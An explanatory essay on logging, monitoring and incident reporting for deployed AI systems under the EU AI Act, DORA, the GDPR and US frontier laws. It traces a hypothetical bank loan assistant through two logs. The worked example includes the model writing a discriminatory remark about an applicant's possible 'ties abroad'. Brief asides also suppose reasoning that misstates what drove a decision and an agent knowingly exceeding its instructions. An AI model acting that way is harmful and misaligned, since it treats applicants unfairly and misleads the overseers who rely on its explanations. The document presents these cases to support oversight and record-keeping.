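# Monitoring, logging and incident reporting for deployed AI systems, compared with software assurance

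## Software assurance, and the duties that begin at release

An organisation that deploys an AI system takes on duties that last as long as the system runs. It must keep records of what the system does, watch for signs of trouble, report serious incidents to certain authorities, and fix their causes. Software companies have kept logs and investigated outages for decades, and standards bodies have written down how to do it well. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since put similar duties into laws about AI. Competent software teams already do much of what those laws require. The rest is required only because AI systems can fail in ways that ordinary programs do not.

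Software assurance is the older practice. NIST's *software assurance*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives two kinds of definition. One, from the US Department of Defense, is a level of confidence that software works as intended and contains no vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker can exploit), whether planted or accidental. The other, from NASA, is a planned set of activities that keep software and its development process in line with requirements and standards. These activities produce evidence for that confidence, so software assurance is the practices and evidence that justify confidence that software does what it should and is free of known weaknesses.

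*Software Assurance Measurement* (Woody and Ellison, 2017) cites an American average of 0.75 defects per function point, a unit that measures a program's size by what it does for its users. At that rate, a program of a thousand function points has about 750 defects. No team finds them all before release, so assurance has to continue afterwards.

### Running a service

A bank might let customers apply for loans on its website. In the ordinary version of this service, a program compares each applicant's income and debts with rules that the bank's credit department wrote, then accepts or refuses the application. An operations team keeps the program running.

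The team works from the log, a time-stamped record of events that the system writes automatically. An audit log holds the entries a later investigator would want, such as which employee opened a customer's file, who changed a lending rule, and when. Nobody reads most of these entries, but the log becomes valuable when a customer disputes a refusal or the bank suspects an employee of opening files without a reason.

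Logs mostly help after the fact. To know whether the service is working now, the team measures it against targets. Google's *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of the company's handbook for operations engineers, defines the usual terms. A service level indicator is a measured quantity, such as the share of requests that succeed or the time a reply takes. A service level objective is the target for that quantity, such as 99% of requests finishing within 100 milliseconds. A service level agreement is a contract with users that sets consequences, such as a rebate, for missing an objective. The team compares its measurements with the objectives, works out how to close any gap, and acts.

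Two details of this practice will matter for AI. First, averages can mislead. In one of Google's examples, a typical request takes about 50 milliseconds but 5% of requests take twenty times as long, and an alarm set on the average would miss changes in that slow 5%. Second, teams accept some failure rather than aim for perfection. They set an error budget, which is the rate at which the service may miss its objective. A service that aims to be available 99.95% of the time has a budget of 0.05%, or about 22 minutes in a 30-day month, and a team that has used it up has good reason to delay the next release.

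Google's engineers also say that correctness, meaning whether the right answer came back, should matter for every system. But ensuring it is usually not the operations team's responsibility, because correctness often depends on the data in the system rather than on the machinery that serves it. In the bank, the credit department is responsible for the lending rules and the operations team for the website. This division works well enough as long as someone has written the rules down.

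### The incident response cycle

Sooner or later something goes wrong that routine adjustment cannot handle. The standard American guide for that case is NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (SP 800-61r3; Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), now in its third revision. It defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, such as a login attempt, and an adverse event as one with a negative consequence, whatever the cause. A cybersecurity incident is a narrower category. It covers occurrences that actually or imminently jeopardise the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or a system, and those that violate or imminently threaten to violate a law, a security policy or the rules of acceptable use. All of the guide's examples involve an attacker.

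The previous revision, from 2012, presented incident response as a cycle of four phases. In preparation, the bank's team would write its procedures and test its backups. In detection and analysis, it would notice that someone was logging in with a stolen password and work out how far the intruder had got. In containment, eradication and recovery, it would lock the account, remove anything the intruder had left behind and restore the damaged data. In post-incident activity, it would draw lessons for the next round of preparation.

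Nelson and colleagues dropped the circular model because incident response had changed. In 2012 incidents were relatively rare, and a separate team could usually handle one in a day or two. Now they are frequent, recovery often takes weeks or months, and lessons drawn only after recovery come too late. The new model follows NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a general catalogue of the security outcomes an organisation should achieve, sorted into six Functions.

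| Function | Outcome | Phase in the 2012 cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The organisation sets its strategy and policy for cybersecurity risk and monitors them | Preparation |
| Identify | It understands its current risks and, under the heading Improvement, collects lessons | Preparation; Improvement also runs through every later phase |
| Protect | It uses safeguards against those risks | Preparation |
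| Detect | It finds and analyses possible attacks | Detection and analysis |
| Respond | It acts on a detected incident | Containment, eradication and recovery |
| Recover | It restores the affected systems and operations | Containment, eradication and recovery |

Only Detect, Respond and Recover are part of incident response itself. The other three Functions cover everyday risk management, which an organisation needs anyway and which also makes incidents fewer and less severe. Organisations can now use lessons from any activity to make improvements at any time. The guide lets them keep another model if it suits them better. It no longer explains response techniques in detail, because these change too quickly and vary too much from place to place.

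### Learning, repairing and checking

When the service is back, the team writes a postmortem, which records the incident, its impact and root causes, what people did about it, and the actions that should prevent a repeat. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, from the same handbook, advises teams to settle in advance what triggers one. Common triggers are any loss of data, an outage beyond a set threshold, and a failure of monitoring, which usually means that a person had to discover the problem by hand. *Postmortem Culture* also advises that the review be blameless, because people who fear punishment hide problems. The reviewers assume that everyone involved meant well and did the right thing with the information they had, and they look for why that information was wrong or incomplete. Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics, where mistakes can kill, and credits it with fewer outages,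 though it gives no figures. It is harder to get the same candour in a compulsory report to an authority that can impose fines.

Some weaknesses come to light before anyone exploits them, often because an outsider reports them. Nelson and colleagues therefore include a process for receiving, analysing and answering such reports. The organisation can then mitigate the risk (for example, by fixing the code), avoid it by switching off the exposed feature, transfer part of it to an insurer, or accept it.

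Fixes can also cause incidents, because every fix is a change to the system. Under change control, somebody assesses each change for risk before it goes live, and the team records it and can undo it. Google's handbook describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service despite thorough testing. The outage lasted four minutes because the engineer rolled the change back at once, and colleagues rewarded the engineer with two bonuses. Someone from outside also reviews the whole arrangement from time to time. Nelson and colleagues list independent audits, self-assessments and third-party assessments among the ways to check whether a response programme works as its owners believe.

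### Post-market surveillance

The duties in AI laws also come from product safety law. A manufacturer tests an insulin pump on a limited number of patients before sale, so it can easily miss a rare harm. If a pump injures one user in 10,000, the chance of even one injury in a trial with 1,000 patients is less than 10%. European law on medical devices therefore requires post-market surveillance, which means the manufacturer must keep collecting and analysing data about the device throughout its life, report serious cases, and correct or recall the device where necessary. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, has its own version called post-market monitoring, which is a provider's planned collection and analysis of data on how its product performs after sale.

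An operations team wants to know whether the service runs and is secure, while a surveillance team wants to know whether the product harms people. Even very simple software can run securely and still harm people. Suppose the bank's program estimates the monthly income of people with weekly wages by multiplying one week's pay by four. A month has about 4.3 weeks, so the program understates their income by about 8% and wrongly refuses some of them. The website is up, replies are fast, and no intruder has touched anything, so the operations team's screen shows that every target is met.

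European AI law draws on both product safety law and software law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, exempts most AI in machinery from the Act's direct application but requires the European Commission to add the Act's requirements, including those on logs, post-market monitoring and incident reports, to the existing safety rules for machines. A high-risk AI system that meets the cybersecurity requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices of all kinds, counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements to the same extent. The AI Act uses a wider definition of harm than either tradition, covering damage to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as injury.

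### The bank buys an assistant

Now the bank replaces its rule-based program with an assistant that reads each application together with the applicant's payslips and account statements, then recommends acceptance or refusal. The bank buys the assistant from a software vendor, which sells it under its own name but built it on a large language model that a third firm supplies over the internet. A large language model is a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next.

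Under the AI Act, the bank is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The vendor is the provider of the system, because it developed the assistant and put it on the market. The third firm is the provider of a general-purpose model, called the "model supplier" here for clarity. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, cites credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The assistant is therefore a high-risk AI system, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban.

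Each firm sees a different part of what happens. The bank knows its applicants and learns who repays. The vendor knows the assistant's code and the standing instructions it sends to the model. The model supplier runs the model and may serve thousands of other customers. Software teams face the same situation in cloud computing, where Nelson and colleagues sensibly recommend that contracts settle who does what in an incident, who may act on whose behalf, and what each party must disclose. They add that a supplier may notice an attack before any customer does, because it can compare events across all of them, but that its privileged access also makes it a risk. This arrangement weakens change control most. If the supplier updates the model, the assistant may start to judge applications differently even though the bank's own records show no change.

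### Three assumptions under strain

The preamble to the Omnibus lists the risks that set AI systems apart: bias, unpredictable model behaviour, poor robustness or accuracy, exposure to attack, and a lack of transparency. Exposure to attack is familiar from other software, but the other risks challenge assumptions that operations teams rarely need to state.

One assumption of software assurance is that the same input gives the same output. An engineer investigating a wrongly refused application can run it through the program again and see the same error. Ordinary software sometimes breaks this assumption, since programs that run several tasks at once can fail on one run and work on the next, but engineers treat this as a bug. In a language model, the variation is part of the design. The model computes a probability for each possible next fragment of text, and the software around it usually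 picks among them partly at random, so the same application can produce two different recommendations. If the assistant wrongly refuses a certain application in 2% of runs, the chance that twenty test runs all come out right is 0.98²⁰, or about two in three. Twenty correct runs therefore put only a loose upper limit on how often the error occurs, and the team has to decide how many runs are enough.

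Software practice also assumes that a fault can be located in the code. The program that multiplied weekly pay by four has one wrong line. An engineer can find it, correct it, add a test and name the root cause in the postmortem. The assistant may have faults like that too, for instance if the vendor's code sends the model the wrong payslip. But suppose the model itself undervalues people with irregular income. That tendency lies in billions of numbers that were adjusted together in training, not written by an engineer. The Commission's overview says that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether someone has been unfairly disadvantaged. The vendor can reword its instructions or filter the model's output, and the model supplier can train the model further. Any of these changes may fix the visible problem, but they may also affect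 how the assistant judges other applicants, and only more testing will show whether they have.

The assumption that I would expect to cause the most trouble is that a specification says what correct means.

 

Woody and Ellison describe assurance as two tasks, establishing that the requirements define the right behaviour and that the finished product satisfies them. Both were manageable for the old program. A rule such as "refuse if repayments would exceed 40% of income" may be unwise, but anyone can check whether the program follows it. The assistant's nearest thing to a specification is an instruction to judge creditworthiness accurately and fairly, which does not settle the right answer for any particular file. The bank eventually learns the answer for people who got a loan, from whether they repay. It never learns the answer for people it refused, so wrongful refusals, the errors that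 matter most to applicants, leave the least evidence. Repeated testing partly deals with random output, and a team can sometimes repair behaviour it cannot explain, but it cannot even count the errors without an agreed idea of a correct answer. Google's division of labour also fails here, because the credit department no longer has a rulebook to be responsible for.

### The laws and their dates

Seven laws recur below. Five are European: the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2 (a directive on the security of networks and information systems), DORA (the Digital Operational Resilience Act, for the financial sector) and the GDPR (the general law on personal data). The other two are American and cover developers of "frontier" models, which MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations.

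| Law | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Providers of such models | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2026 |
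| New York RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 1 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Mainly manufacturers of software and connected devices | 11 September 2026 for reporting; 11 December 2027 for most other duties |
| NIS2 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | National laws due by 17 October 2024 |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, and their critical technology suppliers | 17 January 2025 |
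| GDPR | Organisations that process personal data | 25 May 2018 |

Providers and deployers of high-risk systems in the listed uses originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, gave them sixteen more months because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. It did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. The law firm Cooley notes that these have applied since August 2025, and that the enforcement powers of the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models, kept their start date of 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), suppliers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

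The article requiring post-market monitoring is not in the postponed sections, so on paper it has applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The natural reading is that providers owe no monitoring under the Act before December 2027. Systems already on the market by then stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A vendor that later moved its assistant to a very different model would probably lose that exemption.

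Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes California's SB 53 as the first state law to require standardised safety and transparency disclosures from frontier developers. New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act, which closely follows SB 53, on 27 March 2026. Davis Polk (2026) notes that the RAISE Act places its heaviest obligations on "large frontier developers". Neither law applies to the bank or the vendor unless they develop frontier models.

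For its loan assistant, the bank must already comply with DORA and the GDPR. DORA replaces NIS2's rules on security and incident reporting for banks. The model supplier has duties under the AI Act and, if its model is large enough, under SB 53. The vendor will have most of the high-risk duties and has until December 2027 to prepare for them. The Commission's guidance on how to write a monitoring plan is due only three months before that, on 2 September 2027.

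## Logs: what an AI system has to record

Logging needs the earliest start of everything the vendor must have ready by December 2027, because nobody can write a log after the fact. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) reports that customers who get help from Amazon's cloud incident team after a security incident involving AI lack the model's input and output text, the history of model versions, and the steps that agents took (an agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as running commands or sending messages). Most of those customers presumably did keep logs, but of the kind that suits an ordinary web service. Saul writes of the missing data, "If not collected before the incident, it does not exist." Amazon sells logging services and so has an interest in the advice, but the point is hard to dispute.

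### Four kinds of record

Software teams keep several kinds of records for different purposes. An application log records what a program is doing and what goes wrong, such as a failure to open a payslip. Engineers read it to find out why the program failed. A security audit log records who did what and whether they had permission.

A trace records what happened to one request. A single click on a bank's website may pass through a dozen programs, each with its own log. To connect these logs, the first program gives the request an identifier and passes it on. Each program then records the identifier, when its own step (called a span) began and ended, and which step called it. Software can use these entries to rebuild the request as a tree of spans. Many teams save money by keeping traces for only a sample of requests, perhaps one in a hundred, since that is enough to find a slow database.

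A transcript is the full record of one run of a model or agent. It contains the instructions, the outputs, the calls to tools (other programs that the model can use, such as an income calculator) and, if someone keeps it, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. An investigator reads it to learn what information the model had and what it did next. The bank's old program needed no transcript, because anyone with the application and the rules could reproduce the result.

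These records overlap. For instance, a team that attaches the model's text to each step of a trace also gets a transcript. Together with measurements such as response times, these records make up the system's telemetry, which is all the data a running system sends out about itself.

### What the AI Act requires

Under the basic duty in Article 12 of the AI Act, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The recorded events must help identify situations where the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or may undergo a substantial modification. They must also support the provider's post-market monitoring and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. A substantial modification is a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects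 the system's compliance or purpose.

Article 12 lists specific fields to log for only one use, remote biometric identification, which typically means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database. Such a system must record when each use started and ended, which reference database it searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. If the system fails to recognise somebody, the article does not require it to keep the image. That protects passers-by, but it also means that investigators will find wrong matches much more easily than missed ones.

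The Act does not list what the loan assistant has to record. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers from the German institute aai-institute, concludes that providers have to use their own risk assessment to work out what data they need. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a proposed tool for checking companies' compliance with the Act, treats six fields as mandatory: the system's identifier, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identifier and any risk flags. It also counts logging only a sample of uses as a gap. These readings are sensible, but the article does not state them. If *ComplianceAtlas* is right about sampling, the usual practice of sampling traces is not enough for high-risk AI.

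*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that in the parts of the Act on documentation and record-keeping for high-risk systems, the word "traceability" appears once, without a definition, and the words "agent" and "reasoning" never appear.

In addition to logs, the Act's preamble, which *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces, calls for technical documentation on the system's algorithms, data, training and testing. To explain one decision, an investigator needs both this general description of the system and the log of what it did that day, and has to know which version of the documentation goes with which log entry.

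Two further articles, Article 19 for providers and Article 26(6) for deployers, use almost the same words to set how long logs must be kept. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks must keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial services law already requires. Under Article 21, an authority can demand access to a provider's logs by making a reasoned request.

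Six months is a short time to keep logs of loan decisions, because an applicant may take longer than that to suspect discrimination, and the bank may need years to learn whether its borrowers repay. The aai-institute guide advises keeping logs for whichever legal period is longer, but that is too simple, because data protection law can require earlier deletion.

Both articles cover only logs under the organisation's own control. In the example, the bank controls the records of what its employees did, the vendor those of what the assistant did, and the model supplier those of what happened inside its servers. Neither article binds the supplier, because the supplier provides a general-purpose model and not the high-risk system. The vendor therefore has to record everything it sends to the model and gets back, and its contract with the supplier has to cover whatever only the supplier can see.

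### Two draft standards

The Act gives three purposes for logging and a retention period, and standards are supposed to supply the details engineers need to build a logging system. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two draft standards fit together on logging. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, contains the technical specification. The European prEN 18229-1 builds on it and connects it to the Act.

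The draft in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*, published by the two main European standards bodies, breaks a log entry into familiar parts. An entry can have a timestamp, the identity of the component or person that produced it, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. The draft then sorts the occasions for writing an entry into three groups:

| Trigger | Examples |
|---|---|
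| Operation | Software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and their outcomes |
| Automated monitoring | Signs of bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, drift in the model |
| Human oversight | A person stepping in or reviewing the system |

Software teams know the first group well, while the second depends on measures that someone must compute from the logs as part of monitoring. The provider chooses which events to log according to risk. It must document and justify its criteria, explain any limits that privacy or storage imposed, and specify what happens when the log runs out of space.

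The draft's fields seem less suited to AI than its triggers. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarizes the information to log as mainly error codes, messages and severity, followed by the system's attempts to recover. Almost any program could use that list. But when the assistant wrongly refuses a loan, no error of this kind occurs, because the software worked as its engineers built it to.

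CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* goes further by defining an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that does not happen. If the bank's procedure requires an employee to open the payslips before confirming a refusal, failing to open them is also an event. The draft also defines traceability, which the Act does not. The logs must allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires a record of which version ran.

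If a foreseeable harm is irreversible, the draft also requires the provider to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm. For some systems that could mean years, much longer than the Act's minimum.

Neither standard appears to have been published yet. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* gives 20 August 2026 as the end of the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, when national bodies and others comment on the draft. ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft by June, but DIN, the German standards body, still lists it as a project in its *Artificial intelligence* entry and sells only the December 2025 draft. The European Commission requested standards for high-risk AI in May 2023, and by October 2026 only one, on quality management, had been published as a harmonised standard.

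The two logging drafts are planned for European publication on 30 May and 14 June 2027, according to their catalogue entries, about six months before the duty to log begins. To save time, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft skip the final vote if the enquiry goes well, and defers comments to the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that commenters have already pointed out. The vendor will have to start building from the drafts.

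### What an AI log needs, field by field

The most important addition is the exact version of the model and of the software around it. Suppliers often let customers request a model by a general name, and from time to time they redirect that name to a newer version. The log should hold both the name that the vendor requested and the version that answered, along with the version of the assistant's own code and settings. Even then, the vendor has to trust the supplier's report of which version answered. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) argues that the AI Act points towards a need for version attestation, meaning proof of which model actually ran, but does not define how to provide it.

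The log must also identify the system instructions, the standing text that the vendor sends to the model with every request. Changing one sentence, say from "consider whether income is stable" to "make sure income is stable", could affect thousands of applicants. Engineers should treat this text like code and give every edit a version number. Each log entry can then hold the version number and a hash instead of the full text. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from the text, and it changes if anyone alters a single character.

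The log also has to include the retrieved documents as the model received them. The software may have extracted the wrong figure from a clear photograph of a payslip the applicant uploaded, or cut off the end of a long file. If the assistant searches the bank's lending policy, the log should record the passages it found, because the bank may have revised the policy by the time someone complains.

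Sampling settings control how the software picks among the model's possible outputs. The best known is temperature. The model gives each possible next fragment of text a score *s*, and the software makes each fragment's probability proportional to e^(s/T), where T is the temperature. Suppose the options for an applicant are "accept" and "refuse", and the model's score for "accept" is one point higher. The software picks "accept" about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and above 99% at 0.2. Changing only the temperature could therefore change how often the same applicant is refused.

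For each tool call, the record should contain the tool's name, what the model sent to it, what came back, and the permission under which the call ran. In ordinary software an engineer decides in advance which calls the program can make, whereas an agent's model decides while it runs. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a security standard from OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security. The standard requires audit logs to capture an agent's security-critical actions with their parameters, the time, the outcome and the identity of whoever approved them. Agents usually act through their own accounts and access keys. Saul warns that companies often leave these out of their inventories, so after an attack nobody knows what the agent could reach.

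Filters sit before or after the model and block or change text. The log should record which filter acted, its version, and what it did. Without that entry, an investigator may blame the model for a refusal that came from a filter, or may never learn that the model wrote objectionable text that a filter removed.

When a person reviews a system's recommendation, the log should show who reviewed it, what the screen displayed, whether the person accepted or overrode it, and any reason they gave. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, model versions and errors do not satisfy Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures arise from confusion over who was supposed to decide. It proposes recording each transfer of authority, each point of oversight, and who was responsible for the final decision. Article 12 is short,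 and this interpretation reads a good deal into it. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) takes the more cautious and probably better view that a bare log may satisfy at least part of the recording duty, yet still fail to show that anyone could exercise the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

Finally, because one agent can start others and divide the work among them, the log should identify each agent and record which agent started it, what task that agent handed over, and which permissions came with the task. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that in such systems no single log captures the whole decision, because the evidence is spread across several agents. Traces already link each step to the one that called it, but they do not normally show whether the agent that delegated a task was entitled to do so.

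### OpenTelemetry's conventions

Vendors need shared names for these fields so that one tool can read all their logs. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that many software companies use to produce logs, measurements and traces, is developing such names for generative AI. The versions from late 2025 cover some of the fields better than others.

| Field | OpenTelemetry's conventions, late 2025 |
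|---|---|
| Model version | Separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered |
| System instructions | A field for the text, off by default |
| Retrieved documents | An identifier for the data source |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, random seed and several others |
| Tool calls and permissions | The tool's name and the call's identifier; what went in and came out is off by default; no field for permissions |
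| Filter decisions | The reason the output stopped, which can be a content filter; no field for the filter's version |
| Human overrides | No field |
| Agent identity and parentage | The agent's name and identifier; the trace itself links each step to its parent |

The conventions grew out of engineers' need to find out why a service is slow, expensive or broken, and they work well for that. They are weakest on permissions and human decisions, which matter most to a regulator. A vendor can add its own fields, but other companies' tools will not be able to interpret them.

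The project still labelled the conventions as in development, so names can change between versions, and a vendor that keeps logs for years needs to note which version it used. The standard software also does not record the text of instructions and messages by default, so a vendor that keeps the default settings will have a detailed trace of every request but no transcript.

### One refused loan, logged twice

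Suppose that on 14 March 2028 the bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns €600 a week. The applicant uploaded thirteen weekly payslips, covering three months. The repayments would be €950 a month, and the bank's policy sets a limit of 40% of income. An ordinary web log might contain these lines:

```
2028-03-14 10:42:00  POST /loans/48213/assess   200  7.1s  system
2028-03-14 10:51:02  GET  /loans/48213          200  0.1s  emp-117
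2028-03-14 10:51:30  POST /loans/48213/refuse   200  0.1s  emp-117
```

The code 200 means that a request succeeded, so an operations team would see no problem. But the log also shows that employee 117 had the file open for 28 seconds before refusing the loan and never opened the payslips. The bank can therefore see that its human oversight is weak without a special AI log.

Here is the same refusal in an AI log:

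| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Version 4.2.1, configuration 88 |
| Model | Requested: the supplier's "large" model. Answered: the version of 11 March 2028 |
| System instructions | Version 31, with hash |
| Documents | 11 of 13 payslips; account statements for three months; section 5.2 of the lending policy |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, no fixed seed |
| Tool call | Income calculator: €6,600 over three months, or €2,200 a month. Permission: read this file only |
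| Model's output | Recommend refusal; repayments are 43% of income; applicant "may have ties abroad" |
| Filter | Output filter, version 9, removed the remark about ties abroad |
| Human decision | Employee 117 saw the filtered recommendation and confirmed it, giving no reason |
| Agents | Main assistant, which started a document reader |

The cause of the refusal is now easy to find. The document reader passed on only eleven payslips, perhaps because two photographs were blurred, and the calculator divided their total by three months. The applicant's real income was €2,600 a month, so the repayments are about 37% of income, which is within the limit. A careful engineer could have caught this fault with an ordinary application log if the document reader had written a warning for each payslip it could not read.

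The bank needs the AI log to answer other questions. The log records that the supplier had changed the model three days earlier, so the bank can check whether refusals rose after 11 March. It also records that the model's output included a remark about the applicant's possible ties abroad. The employee never saw that remark, and neither the web log nor the refusal letter would contain it. Given the Act's concern with fundamental rights, the remark may be the most serious thing in the file, because the assistant may be treating people of foreign origin worse even when all their payslips arrived.

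The log cannot show whether the suspicion about ties abroad influenced the recommendation, because the income figure alone might have led to a refusal. An engineer would want to run the application again without whatever prompted the remark and see what changes.

### Why a replay may give a different answer

Replaying the assistant may give a different result even if nobody changes anything. The simplest reason is that the software picks its output partly at random, and it repeats its choices only if the replay uses the same seed (the number that starts the random number generator).

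Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always takes the most probable fragment, does not guarantee the same answer each time. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In the usual 64-bit format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model performs billions of such operations for every fragment. Suppliers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the group can change the order in which the chips add numbers. The difference usually has no effect, but when two fragments are almost equally probable, it can change which one the software picks. The rest of the answer may then diverge, because the model builds on what it has already written.

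The model and its inputs can also change. The supplier may have withdrawn the model version of 11 March, the lending policy may have changed, and a tool that looks up today's interest rate will return a new figure. A vendor can reduce these problems by replaying the recorded documents and tool results instead of fetching new ones, which is another reason to log them. But the vendor still has to log the output when the system produces it, because the vendor cannot count on reproducing it later.

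Replays are still useful in large numbers. Suppose the vendor corrects the income figure, then runs the application 200 times with no other changes and 200 times without the details that might suggest foreign origin. If the assistant recommends refusal in 120 runs of the first group and 90 of the second, the difference is 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5. This is good evidence that those details affect the assistant's recommendations, but it does not prove that they decided the outcome on 14 March, since the assistant would often have recommended refusal without them.

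### The case against logging everything

Full logging has drawbacks. Account statements can reveal illness, religion or union membership, for example, and a log that copies them creates a second store of sensitive data that thieves or curious employees could read. Under the GDPR, the bank may collect only the personal data it needs and keep it only as long as necessary. The logs may also expose trade secrets, such as the vendor's instructions or the bank's lending policy. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down.

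For the loan assistant, cost is the weakest of these objections. If each run produces two megabytes of text and the bank handles 10,000 applications a month, the logs grow by 20 gigabytes a month, which is little for a bank to store. The objection is much stronger for systems that process continuous video or for large numbers of agents that work around the clock.

Privacy is the hardest part of logging, and the draft standards address it mainly by choosing which events to log according to risk. In the aai-institute guide, the provider identifies situations that could lead to harm, decides what it would need to know about each, asks the developers whether existing logs already show it, and weighs the benefit of any new entry against its drawbacks. This is reasonable, but it works only for risks that somebody foresaw. The introduction to the ISO/IEC 24970 draft says that developers cannot fully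 know what is important to log until the system is running. The European draft therefore has a clause on continually reassessing the choice of events. For the first months of a new system, it seems wise to log more than the risk assessment calls for and cut back later.

Another answer is redaction, in which software removes names and account numbers, or replaces them with codes and stores the key elsewhere. But someone with the rest of a bank statement may still be able to work out whose it is. Heavy redaction also destroys evidence needed to monitor a system whose main danger is unfair treatment. If the vendor removes every sign of the applicant's origin from the log, nobody can later check whether the assistant discriminated on that ground.

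Tiered retention and access control avoid this conflict better. The bank could keep full transcripts for a limited period, and keep the versions, hashes, decisions and times for longer. If an applicant complains within the first period, the bank could exempt that person's transcript from deletion. Both drafts would allow such a scheme, though the European draft's rule on irreversible harm may make the first period much longer.

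With access control, an engineer investigating slow replies can see times and error codes, but only a small complaints team can open the text. The ISO/IEC 24970 draft requires an organisation to protect logged information with these different purposes in mind. According to VDE's summary, outsiders may have access only if they hold the necessary permissions, can store the data securely and will delete it when they no longer need it. The bank should also record who reads the logs.

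Hashes partly solve the problem of trade secrets. The vendor can keep its instructions secret and give the bank only a hash of them for each decision. In a dispute, the vendor can show the text to an authority, which can recompute the hash and confirm that this version was in use. The AI Act binds the authorities to confidentiality. But the bank still has to rely on instructions it cannot read.

### Should anyone keep the model's reasoning?

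Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and it is unsettled whether a log should include it. The Act does not mention such reasoning. Arguably, the reasoning helps to identify risky situations and so would fall under the first purpose of Article 12. But a provider that left it out could reply that the article requires it to record events, and that inputs, outputs and actions cover those.

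The argument for keeping the model's reasoning is that it can contain information that appears nowhere else. In the example, a filter caught the model's remark about ties abroad because the remark was in the output. The model could just as easily have made the remark in its reasoning and left it out of the recommendation. An agent's reasoning may also show whether it misread an instruction or knowingly went beyond it, which require different fixes.

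A model's written reasoning is generated text, and it may not match the computation that produced the answer. A model can cite repayment ratios to explain a loan decision when the applicant's postcode changed the outcome. A bank that treats the reasoning as accurate might therefore give applicants false explanations. The reasoning may also contain guesses about a person's health or family that the bank never asked for and has no right to hold. Some model suppliers return only a summary of the reasoning, partly to prevent competitors from training their own models on the full text, so the summary may be all the vendor can log.

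For the loan assistant, a sensible compromise would be to keep whatever reasoning the supplier returns, marked as full or summarised, let only investigators read it, and delete it as soon as the law and the complaints process allow. Investigators can use it as a lead: if it suggests that the applicant's origin affected the decision, they can test that with repeated runs. They still have to run the tests if it contains nothing suspicious. The case for keeping the full text is stronger for agents that can move money or change other systems, because an investigator may need to know what the agent was trying to do before deciding what else to check.

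## Monitoring: noticing that a system in use has got worse

An operations team watches whether a service is up, how long it takes to reply (its latency) and how often it returns an error. The loan assistant was working normally by all three measures on 14 March 2028, when it left out two payslips and recommended refusing an applicant who qualified. Latency can improve as quality falls, because an assistant that reads fewer pages finishes sooner.

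Service monitoring takes little human work because software can detect many of its own failures. If a database does not respond within five seconds, the program that called it can record an error automatically. A wrong recommendation triggers no such error. Somebody has to compare it with the correct answer, which may not exist yet, and repeat this for enough applications to distinguish a real decline from chance. Post-market monitoring therefore takes much more human work than service monitoring.

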